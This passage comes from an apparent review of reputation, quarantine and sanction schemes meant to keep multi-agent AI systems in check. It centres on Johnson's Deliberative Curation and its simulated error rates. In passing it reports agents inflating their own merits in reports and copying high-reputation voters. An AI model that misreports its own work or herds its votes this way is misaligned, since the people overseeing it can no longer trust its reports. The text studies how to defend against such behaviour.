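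These agents were exaggerating their own merits, not accusing others, so the result may not carry over to false reports. Researchers could test this on Ye and Steinhardt's platforms by telling only some agents the scoring formula and their current score. If a larger share of the informed agents' reports were valid, the penalty would have improved their judgement or their honesty. If they just filed fewer reports of every kind, it would have deterred valid reports along with false ones.

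### Separating faulty agents from hostile ones

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a system for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Unlike Backfire and EscRepVote, it takes into account why an agent filed a false report. Agents can dispute an entry that the group has accepted, and a new panel of reviewers then decides whether to keep it. An agent loses reputation if its dispute fails and gains some if it succeeds. An urgent report can hide an entry almost at once, so it carries a larger penalty if it proves unfounded. If an entry survives a dispute, its author receives a bonus, which partly compensates for the mistaken accusation.

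Old evidence also loses weight in Johnson's system. At the rate used in his simulations, an event keeps about 37% of its original weight after 100 rounds. An honest agent can therefore recover from its early mistakes, which is much harder under EscRepVote.

Johnson's main addition is to distinguish quarantine from punishment. If an agent's errors look random, the system treats it as faulty. It gives the agent's votes less weight and puts its contributions in a low-priority queue, but doesn't move it closer to a ban. If the errors show a consistent bias, the system treats the agent as hostile and applies warnings, limits on activity, suspension and finally a ban. Quarantine has a time limit, and an agent that hasn't been repaired by then faces the ordinary sanctions.

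This would protect an agent with a software fault, but it might not protect one that applies the wrong rule. The newcomer who reports neighbours for drying laundry makes the same mistake every time, so the errors look systematic even though the newcomer means no harm.

Johnson also doubts that penalties will deter many agents, because some keep no memory between sessions and won't know they have been sanctioned. He therefore relies partly on containment, or restricting what an agent can do whether or not it learns anything. EscRepVote also restricts agents in this way.

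Johnson argues informally that the system keeps the probability of seriously sanctioning an honest or faulty agent below some limit, but he doesn't calculate the limit. He gives three reasons. The first is that the system counts violations over a long window of 50 rounds, so occasional errors shouldn't lead to serious sanctions. But a longer window includes more errors, which makes a wrongful sanction more likely unless the number of violations needed for a sanction also rises. If an honest agent makes an error in 2% of rounds and three errors trigger a sanction, the chance of a sanction is about 0.1% in a window of 10 rounds and 8% in a window of 50. The second reason is that the system quarantines faulty agents instead of seriously sanctioning them, but this depends on diagnosing them correctly. The third is that the system can reverse a wrong diagnosis later, which shortens a wrongful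 sanction but doesn't prevent it.

His simulations don't show how often the system would punish innocent agents. He ran 100 programmed agents, not language models, for 500 rounds, and none accumulated enough violations to trigger a sanction. His results still list false positive rates for serious sanctions of 3.3% with fewer hostile agents and 6.8% with more, but the rates were identical when he switched sanctions off.

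The simulations do support two other parts of the design. With more hostile agents, 80.7% of the entries that the full system accepted were good, compared with 73.8% when votes didn't depend on reputation. When agents could see one another's votes before deciding, the share fell to 72.1%, because some agents copied the voter with the highest reputation. The same copying could affect a system that combines several agents' accusations, which is a reason to keep each accusation hidden until all of them are in.
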